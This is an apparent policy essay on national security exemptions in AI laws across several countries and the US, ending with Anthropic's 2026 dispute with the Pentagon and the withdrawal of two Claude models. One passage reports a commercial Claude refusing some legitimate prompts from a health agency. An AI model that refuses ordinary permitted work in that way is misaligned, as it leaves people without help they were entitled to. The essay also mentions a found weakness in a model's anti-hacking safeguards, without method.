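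In December the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asks the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The UN thus addresses military AI separately, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty has no military counterpart. Neither UN resolution is legally binding.

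### Who gains authority under the treaty

A model's strategic importance does not trigger either of the treaty's exemptions. The security clause covers activities related to protecting national security, and the defence clause covers matters of national defence. A government whose cyber-defences relied on a private company's model might stretch the security clause to cover that model, and no court under the treaty could stop it. But the government could equally decide to apply the treaty.

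The security clause relieves a government of an international duty to supervise certain activities, but a civilian regulator keeps whatever powers national law gives it. The treaty expressly allows countries to offer more protection than it requires.

The treaty does not give security agencies any power over companies or models. Its closest provision to emergency intervention requires each party to assess whether to ban or suspend AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. National law would determine whether a civilian regulator or a security agency could enforce such a ban.

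## Exemptions in South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Vietnam, and China's different arrangement

EU institutions cite the treaties to justify leaving national security to the member states. Countries outside the EU cannot use that argument, but many have put similar national security exclusions into their AI laws and bills.

In the best available survey, Schwab and colleagues report that exclusions for defence and national security recur across their twenty jurisdictions, which include South Korea, Canada and Brazil but not Vietnam or China. They give no exact count because they left defence and security rules out of their mapping. Governments often do not publish such rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. This weakens a common argument for the exemptions, that intelligence services follow separate rules of their own, because the public can read the exemptions but not always the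 rules that are supposed to replace the civilian law.

### South Korea: a decree draws the boundary

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, passed the National Assembly on 26 December 2024. It took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. To be excluded under Article 4(2), AI must serve only defence or national security purposes, as in the EU, and must also be specified in a presidential decree.

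English accounts of the first condition differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes systems "developed and deployed exclusively" for these purposes, while a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, has "developed or used solely". The difference would matter if an army bought a commercial product that was not developed for defence. The Act would still cover the army's copy under the first reading, but the copy could be exempt under the second. The science ministry, which administers the Act, refers only to AI *used* solely for defence or security, which favours the second reading.

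South Korea's constitution lets the president legislate by decree on matters that a statute has delegated or that are necessary to enforce a statute. The cabinet must deliberate on the draft, but the National Assembly does not vote on it. The science ministry wrote this decree. It took a draft to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025, published it nine days later, and invited formal comments from 12 November to 22 December (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported two days after the deadline that the ministry would finalize the text largely as drafted. The comments had focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it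 took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026).

Article 2 of the draft decree defines which kinds of work count as defence and security tasks. The agency that runs a program makes the first judgement about whether the program does only that work, and the president does not approve systems one by one.

The second condition could make the Korean exclusion narrower than the EU's, since a genuine security purpose is not enough if the decree doesn't list the task. But the executive controls the intelligence service and also writes the list, which it or a later government could change quickly. The government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, less than six months after the original took effect, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). That revision dealt with public procurement,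 start-ups and support for disadvantaged users, and nothing suggests that it changed the exclusion.

The statute limits what a decree can exempt. A decree that exempted the tax office's fraud software, for example, would go beyond "defence or national security". South Korean courts may refuse to apply a decree that exceeds its statute, but only when the outcome of a case depends on that decree.

The exclusion appeared late in the legislative process, when a committee merged nineteen bills into one after only two meetings of the subcommittee reviewing them. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two digital rights groups, traces the exclusion to a request from the National Intelligence Service. The government and the Assembly answered objections by saying that separate legislation should govern defence and security AI.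 Chang and colleagues reply that nobody knows when such legislation will come, and that the Assembly could have covered these systems from the start and made special rules for them later.

The critics' approach is better because if the general law applies until a special law replaces it, a government that wants looser rules for its intelligence service has a reason to write them. Under the Act as passed, the government loses nothing by leaving the gap open. The critics were more uneasy because the vote came weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol had declared martial law, in which the military took part, and because the National Intelligence Service has a long record of human rights violations and political interference.

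The civilian law still covers much that matters to national security. The Act places heavier duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in energy supply and in the safe operation of nuclear facilities, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law. The category also includes the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests, so police forces are not automatically exempt.

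Developers of the largest models also have civilian duties. The draft decree set the threshold for safety obligations at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of models above that threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users, so an American company that sold a frontier model to both the public and the South Korean army would still have these duties.

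The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), which is negligible for a developer of frontier models, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

South Korea's data protection authority, another civilian body, has acted more broadly. In February 2025 it announced the suspension of new downloads of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, over possible breaches of privacy law, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Several ministries, including defence, had already blocked the app, but only on their own computers. Although security concerns about a Chinese product were part of the public debate, the privacy regulator was the body that restricted downloads by the public.

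A border agency might also escape the heavier duties on high-impact systems without invoking the national security exclusion. Chang and colleagues describe an upgrade of immigration control at Incheon Airport in which the authorities gave AI developers travellers' facial data without the travellers' consent. The high-impact list mentions biometrics for investigations and arrests, and Chang and colleagues consider it unclear whether other uses of biometric data count.

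### Canada: named agencies and an open list

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the act's exclusions never took effect. They are still worth studying because they were based on control by an agency, regardless of purpose.

Section 3 of the Act would have exempted federal government institutions, as defined in Canada's Privacy Act. It would also have exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the minister of national defence, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The second exemption mattered mainly to contractors. A company that built an image-analysis tool under the defence minister's direction would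 have had no duties under the Act for that tool, but would still have had them for whatever it sold elsewhere.

The cabinet could also add to the list, by regulation, any other person responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency. Section 3 did not require that the department or agency do security work, that the addition be necessary, or that it expire. Critics expected the cabinet to add the head of the national police or the border agency, but the wording would also have allowed it to add the head of a provincial welfare department.

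In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview AI, a service that matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet. The AI bill would not have bound the police, because they are a government institution, but it could have bound a company that supplied them with a comparable tool. If the cabinet had added the head of the police to the exemption's list of officials, and the tool had been under that person's direction or control, the bill would not have bound the supplier either. The Privacy Act would still have applied to the police.

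The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of Canadian organizations that follows counter-terrorism policy, was among those who opposed the exclusion. It objected that private companies' technology would escape the law where it could do people the most harm, and that ministers could extend the exclusion without a vote in Parliament. Supporters could answer that other bodies already review Canada's intelligence agencies, including the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which has access to classified files. That answer works for the three agencies named in the bill but is weaker for any agency added later, because the cabinet did not have to show that another body reviewed it.

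Section 17 of the same bill would have let the civilian minister responsible for the Act order anyone in charge of a high-impact system to stop using it or offering it, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. The exclusion would have blocked such an order only for products that the listed agencies directed or controlled. If a commercial model with dangerous hacking skills counted as high-impact, the minister could have used this power against it even if the Canadian army was a customer, as long as the army did not direct or control it. The bill gave the listed agencies no comparable power over companies.

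### Brazil and Vietnam

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, has a narrower exclusion. The version that the Senate approved in December 2024 excludes systems developed and used "solely and exclusively" for national defence. It mentions neither national security nor intelligence, so a civilian intelligence service would have to argue that its work was defence to be exempt. The bill does cover police work, since it restricts live face recognition in public places and lists the situations in which police may use it.

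The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies after the Senate vote. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to the end of July 2026, describe Brazil as still legislating, so deputies can change the bill's wording. Intelligence and police bodies that want a wider exclusion have a reason to press for one at this stage, as South Korea's intelligence service successfully did.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law excludes AI activities that serve only defence, security or cipher work (the state's own encryption service). Because the text does not limit "security" to national security, the exclusion may cover some ordinary policing, which Brazil's and South Korea's texts keep under civilian rules. As in the EU, a company that sells a system for an excluded use and also sells it to banks is still covered by the law for the sales to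 banks.

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads on the AI law, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is the main authority for data protection and cybersecurity. An AI company in Vietnam therefore deals with a security agency over its customers' data whether or not the exclusion applies to its product. In South Korea and Brazil, civilian authorities oversee data protection.

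### China: security inside the civilian rules

In China the overlap is much greater. China has no single AI statute comparable to the EU's. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how the government has regulated one use at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2022, then deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. The main rules on chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

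Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity. The others are the planning commission, the ministries of education, science and industry, the broadcasting regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Each supervises generative AI within its own field. An internal security body therefore helped write the civilian rules and helps enforce them. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, was not among the seven.

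China's rules include security aims among the duties they place on AI providers. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security or harms the country's image. It also forbids discrimination and protects privacy and intellectual property. A company must meet all of these requirements to offer a chatbot, and the regulator can apply the same rules when a problem concerns the state.

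A technical document from February 2024 turned the principles into tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates core socialist values. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the ones used in testing. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Staff who prepare a conformity assessment at a European company have no comparable duty to protect the political system.

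Services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The authorities may ask how a company obtained and labelled its training data and how its algorithm works, and the company must give them technical help. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. Politically important products are therefore subject to more of the civilian rules, whereas Western critics of exemptions fear that such products will be excused from them.

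Chun and colleagues describe Chinese AI regulation as the work of mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks who revise drafts over time, while provinces compete for investment. Local officials look mainly at whether the results fit the party's ideology. On this account, the security services do not run Chinese AI policy. The final Interim Measures were also milder than the April 2023 draft. They call for effective measures to improve accuracy, whereas the draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate.

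China's military is outside these rules too, but for a different reason. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to an organization that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A model that the army keeps on its own computers therefore needs no national security exemption, just as a bank's internal model needs none. China's Data Security Law leaves the rules for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

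Other statutes give the security agencies powers over companies. The Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, subject to an approval procedure. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work. If a Chinese developer built a highly strategic model, these agencies would already have a legal basis for demanding the developer's help, and the civilian regulator would keep its authority over the public version. Security agencies are therefore heavily involved in private AI in China, even though China lacks the kind of exemption that is supposed to cause such involvement.

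### What the drafting choices change

Suppose an army buys a face-matching system to guard its bases and later uses it to check the identity of civilians who apply for office jobs at the defence ministry. The Canadian bill would still have exempted the system, because the defence minister would still have controlled it. In South Korea and Vietnam, the system would lose its exemption because it would no longer serve only defence or security, unless the ministry could present recruitment checks as a security task. Brazil's bill is stricter because it also requires the system to have been developed only for defence.

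A private company might decide on its own to build an AI tool that protects power stations from foreign hackers. The Canadian bill could have covered this tool despite its security value, because the exemption depended on direction by a listed agency. Vietnam's exemption depends on purpose, so the company could argue that its activity serves only security. In South Korea, the company would have to show that its work is among the tasks listed in the decree, and energy supply is on the high-impact list, which weighs against an exemption.

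The agency test is easier to check than a purpose test like the one in the EU's Act. A court or a journalist can usually establish who controls a system, perhaps from a contract, without learning what the system is for. A system's purpose is harder to dispute because the agency holds the evidence. But the agency test exempts all of a listed agency's uses, harmless or harmful, even software that sorts job applications. The US category of national security systems is a third approach, based on both what a system does and who runs it.

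If South Korea's or Canada's legislators had written a closed list of excluded tasks or agencies, a government that wanted to add to it would have had to take the political risk of a new statute and a public debate. An open power lets ministers extend the list when few people are paying attention. Such a power is defensible because agencies are renamed, new ones appear, and a parliament may take years to amend a law. An expiry date would let ministers keep the list current without making every addition permanent, but neither text had one.

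How closely a court can review an exemption depends on the conditions the legislature has set. South Korea's statute requires a task in the decree to concern defence or national security, so judges can check whether it does. Canada's bill gave judges almost no test to apply, because any department or agency would qualify. A judge might still have found an absurd addition unreasonable, but a challenger could not have shown that the cabinet had ignored a condition that was not in the bill. In Brazil and Vietnam, an agency can act as if a particular system is exempt without an order or decree, which gives the government less opportunity for abuse but also leaves less to challenge.

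The narrowest clause would combine the Canadian and South Korean ideas by listing a few agencies in the statute and exempting their systems only while they are used solely for defence or security. The army's recruitment checks and the power-station tool would then fall under the civilian law. An intelligence service would lose little that it needs for secret work, but it would have to follow the general rules in its ordinary administration. An auditor could learn how the service screens job applicants without seeing its surveillance targets.

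## The separate US rules for national security systems

US rules for government AI exempt national security systems, whose definition already combines an agency test with a purpose test. The system's user must be a federal agency or an organization working for one, such as a contractor. *National security system*, a glossary entry from the federal standards institute NIST, lists the qualifying functions: intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission.

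Routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, does not count as mission-critical work, but any system qualifies as a national security system if its information must stay classified at all times. The army's software for screening job applicants would therefore normally be an ordinary system. An intelligence service could still claim the exemption for a payroll program that names undercover officers.

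Congress wrote the definition of a national security system for computer security and purchasing, long before language models became a concern. A closely related list, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), covers only systems that the government operates itself. Neither list includes a technology's power or importance as a criterion.

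The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, excludes AI that is part of a national security system from its rules for federal AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, OMB's first memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, set requirements for risk assessments, transparency and safeguards. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and kept the exclusion. The law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that the 2025 exclusion is explicit, and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* identifies another in M-25-22, the companion memorandum on buying AI.

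The 2025 rules are looser in some respects. The Biden administration had required agencies to look for discrimination in systems that affected people's rights and, where practicable, to let people opt for a human instead. The Trump administration dropped both duties but kept core safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Both administrations' memoranda are addressed to agencies and give OMB no authority over AI companies, whose duties to the government come from their contracts and from other laws.

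### One language model in two offices

Suppose the government buys a language model and uses it in two places. A benefits office uses it to read applications for disability payments and recommend whether to approve them. An intelligence agency uses it to read intercepted messages and recommend whom an analyst should investigate.

M-25-21 applies in the benefits office. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* quotes the memo's test, under which AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on people. A tool whose recommendations officials usually follow would meet this test, but one that only corrected the spelling in letters would not. Before using a high-impact tool, the office must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the tool's performance and train the staff.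 Officials must be able to overrule the tool, and applicants must be able to appeal.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, but the agency must publish the waiver and its justification, according to Hunton. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually. A lawyer for rejected applicants can therefore find out that the system exists and ask how the office tested it.

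None of these duties applies to the intelligence agency's system, because its function involves intelligence activities. The agency must still obey the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and its own internal rules. But the person the model flags will probably never find out, and so has no practical way to appeal. Any duty to test the model comes from separate rules for security agencies, which President Trump replaced in June 2026.

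### What governs AI inside the exemption

The older rules came from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum directed security agencies to adopt AI faster. ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* reported that it also required a framework for governance and risk management.

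The framework was the security agencies' counterpart to M-24-10, and it banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also had to warn readers when an intelligence report was based solely on AI output.

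Agencies could put AI to other sensitive uses if they assessed the risks, tested the system and trained its operators. One such use was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, so these safeguards would probably have applied to the intelligence analyst's tool if it fed into such decisions. Senior officials could waive the safeguards, as in civilian agencies, but the public would usually not find out.

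The Defense Department regulates autonomous weapons separately, under Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and underwent a major revision in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It permits such weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) says people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon and recommends updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

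### What the June 2026 memorandum repealed and kept

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance produced under NSM-25, so the list of banned uses appears to have been rescinded too.

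NSPM-11 has a shorter list of prohibited uses. Security agencies may not use American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance clause adds little, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The public text has no counterpart to the specific rules on biometric inference, casualty estimates or nuclear decisions. Congress has partly filled the gap on nuclear weapons. Its defence authorization act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision.

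Directive 3000.09 remained in force, but NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there has been no public sign of a revised version. The memorandum also kept the approach of parallel rules for security agencies. By the same date, OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that matched civilian requirements, such as those in M-25-21, as closely as "appropriate". A policy that followed M-25-21 closely could restore many of the lost safeguards for the intelligence analyst's tool, but the word "appropriate" gives the drafters wide discretion. A classified annex covers further matters.

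The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". That description fits some of the old framework's provisions on discrimination better than it fits the rule about nuclear weapons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) replied that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Judging by the public text, the criticism is fair, because a general promise to respect civil liberties gives officials much less guidance than a list of prohibitions.

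### Who checks compliance, and what Congress has proposed

The officials who run national security systems also supervise most of them. The defence secretary is responsible for the Pentagon's systems, the director of national intelligence for those of the intelligence agencies, and other agency heads for their own. NSPM-11 gives no one the right to sue to enforce it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, as can the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

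A 2026 GAO audit suggests that the Pentagon's internal supervision is weak, and a directive that requires careful review is less effective when few people are available to do it. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the auditors found the department's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. The main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

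The change in June also showed how easily a president can undo a predecessor's memorandum, whereas a statute would be harder to remove. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts on the June memorandum, also ends with what Congress should do next.

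The bill's first two prohibitions closely match the limits that Anthropic had tried to keep in its contracts.

### Anthropic's contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and have had their own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history that both sides accept. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million with those prohibitions in place.

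Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions in its terms. The prohibitions were still stricter than the government's own rules, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that all its AI contracts include the "any lawful use" wording. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

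Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would protect people only from surveillance that the law already restricts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

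Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Thayer (2026) made the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because officers cannot base plans on a tool whose maker may object.

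On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth used two statutes, and the difference between them has shaped the litigation. Section 3252 of Title 10, which grew out of a 2010 law, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, the same category that OMB's memoranda exempt. The exclusion must address a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

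The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate technology that the government buys, not only national security systems, and the heads of civilian agencies can use it too. Companies can challenge an exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 law as rarely used and says the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead.

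Anthropic brought cases in both courts on 9 March. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the first decisions, District Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

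### The August ruling for Anthropic

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused section 3252. She ruled for the government on a separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against individual agencies. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

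The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. Each new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before use. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than similar AI models.

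Judge Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted its remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

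The Defense Production Act threat is less contradictory than it looks, because a buyer can need a product and also fear its supplier, and an order under the Act would have required Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions that the Pentagon objected to. Michael's email and the work on Mythos are harder to explain if officials really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models.

Judge Lin also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. That ban was the most far-reaching part of his announcement, because Anthropic could have lost civilian customers that also sold to the military.

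### The September ruling for the government

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

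In response to the point that Anthropic cannot access an installed model, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". A 2025 incident gives this some support. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The model refused without anyone intervening remotely. But the agency was not using Claude Gov, and the Pentagon can test a new version for refusals before replacing the old one.

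The majority also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said it raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Judge Lin had noted that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

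Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so she read "manipulation" as requiring deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat.

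The dissent's reading is better, though the majority is right about one part of the text. Congress used "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach more kinds of supplier. That change does not show that Congress also wanted to reach more kinds of conduct. The majority's definition could apply to any AI company, because they all train their models to behave in some ways and not in others.

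The two rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252, whose definition is narrower. They differ more seriously about the facts. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Both motives are plausible, since Anthropic was refusing the term and criticizing the policy at the same time.

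On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but the section 3252 designation has no effect.

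### Power from procurement law

The exemption depended on how agencies used a model, and strategic importance alone did not trigger it. Claude became part of national security systems when security agencies used it for military and intelligence work, but not when a health agency used it.

No civilian regulator lost authority over Anthropic either. OMB's rules still applied to civilian agencies' use of AI, and OMB had never had power over Anthropic itself. Federal judges were the effective check on the Pentagon, since they could review the designation even though it concerned national security.

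On the third question, a security agency did have real power. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the court evidence of potential contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The exemption for national security systems freed the Pentagon's use of Claude from OMB's AI rules, but the power to exclude a supplier came from procurement statutes that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018 for other purposes. The broader of the two statutes does not depend on a system being in the exempt category.

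Procurement law has also let the president extend the Pentagon's position to every security agency. Freedberg (2026) connects NSPM-11 to the dispute in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Under the White House text of the memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

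Private limits of the kind Anthropic wanted will therefore be hard to keep in new security contracts. They were always fragile, because they depended on the government needing a particular supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and *The Information* reported that Amodei had dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo. If Congress wants such limits to apply whichever company wins the contract, it will have to write them into law.

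As a customer, the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude and tell its contractors not to use it in their work for the military, but it could not use either supply chain law to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. The order that took two of the company's models offline in June came from the Commerce Department under export law.

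## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. By Friday night Anthropic had withdrawn both models worldwide because of a letter from the Commerce Department.

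### From release to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

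Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

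Accounts of Friday, 12 June differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. An administration official said the government had already spent hours asking the company to withdraw the latest model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

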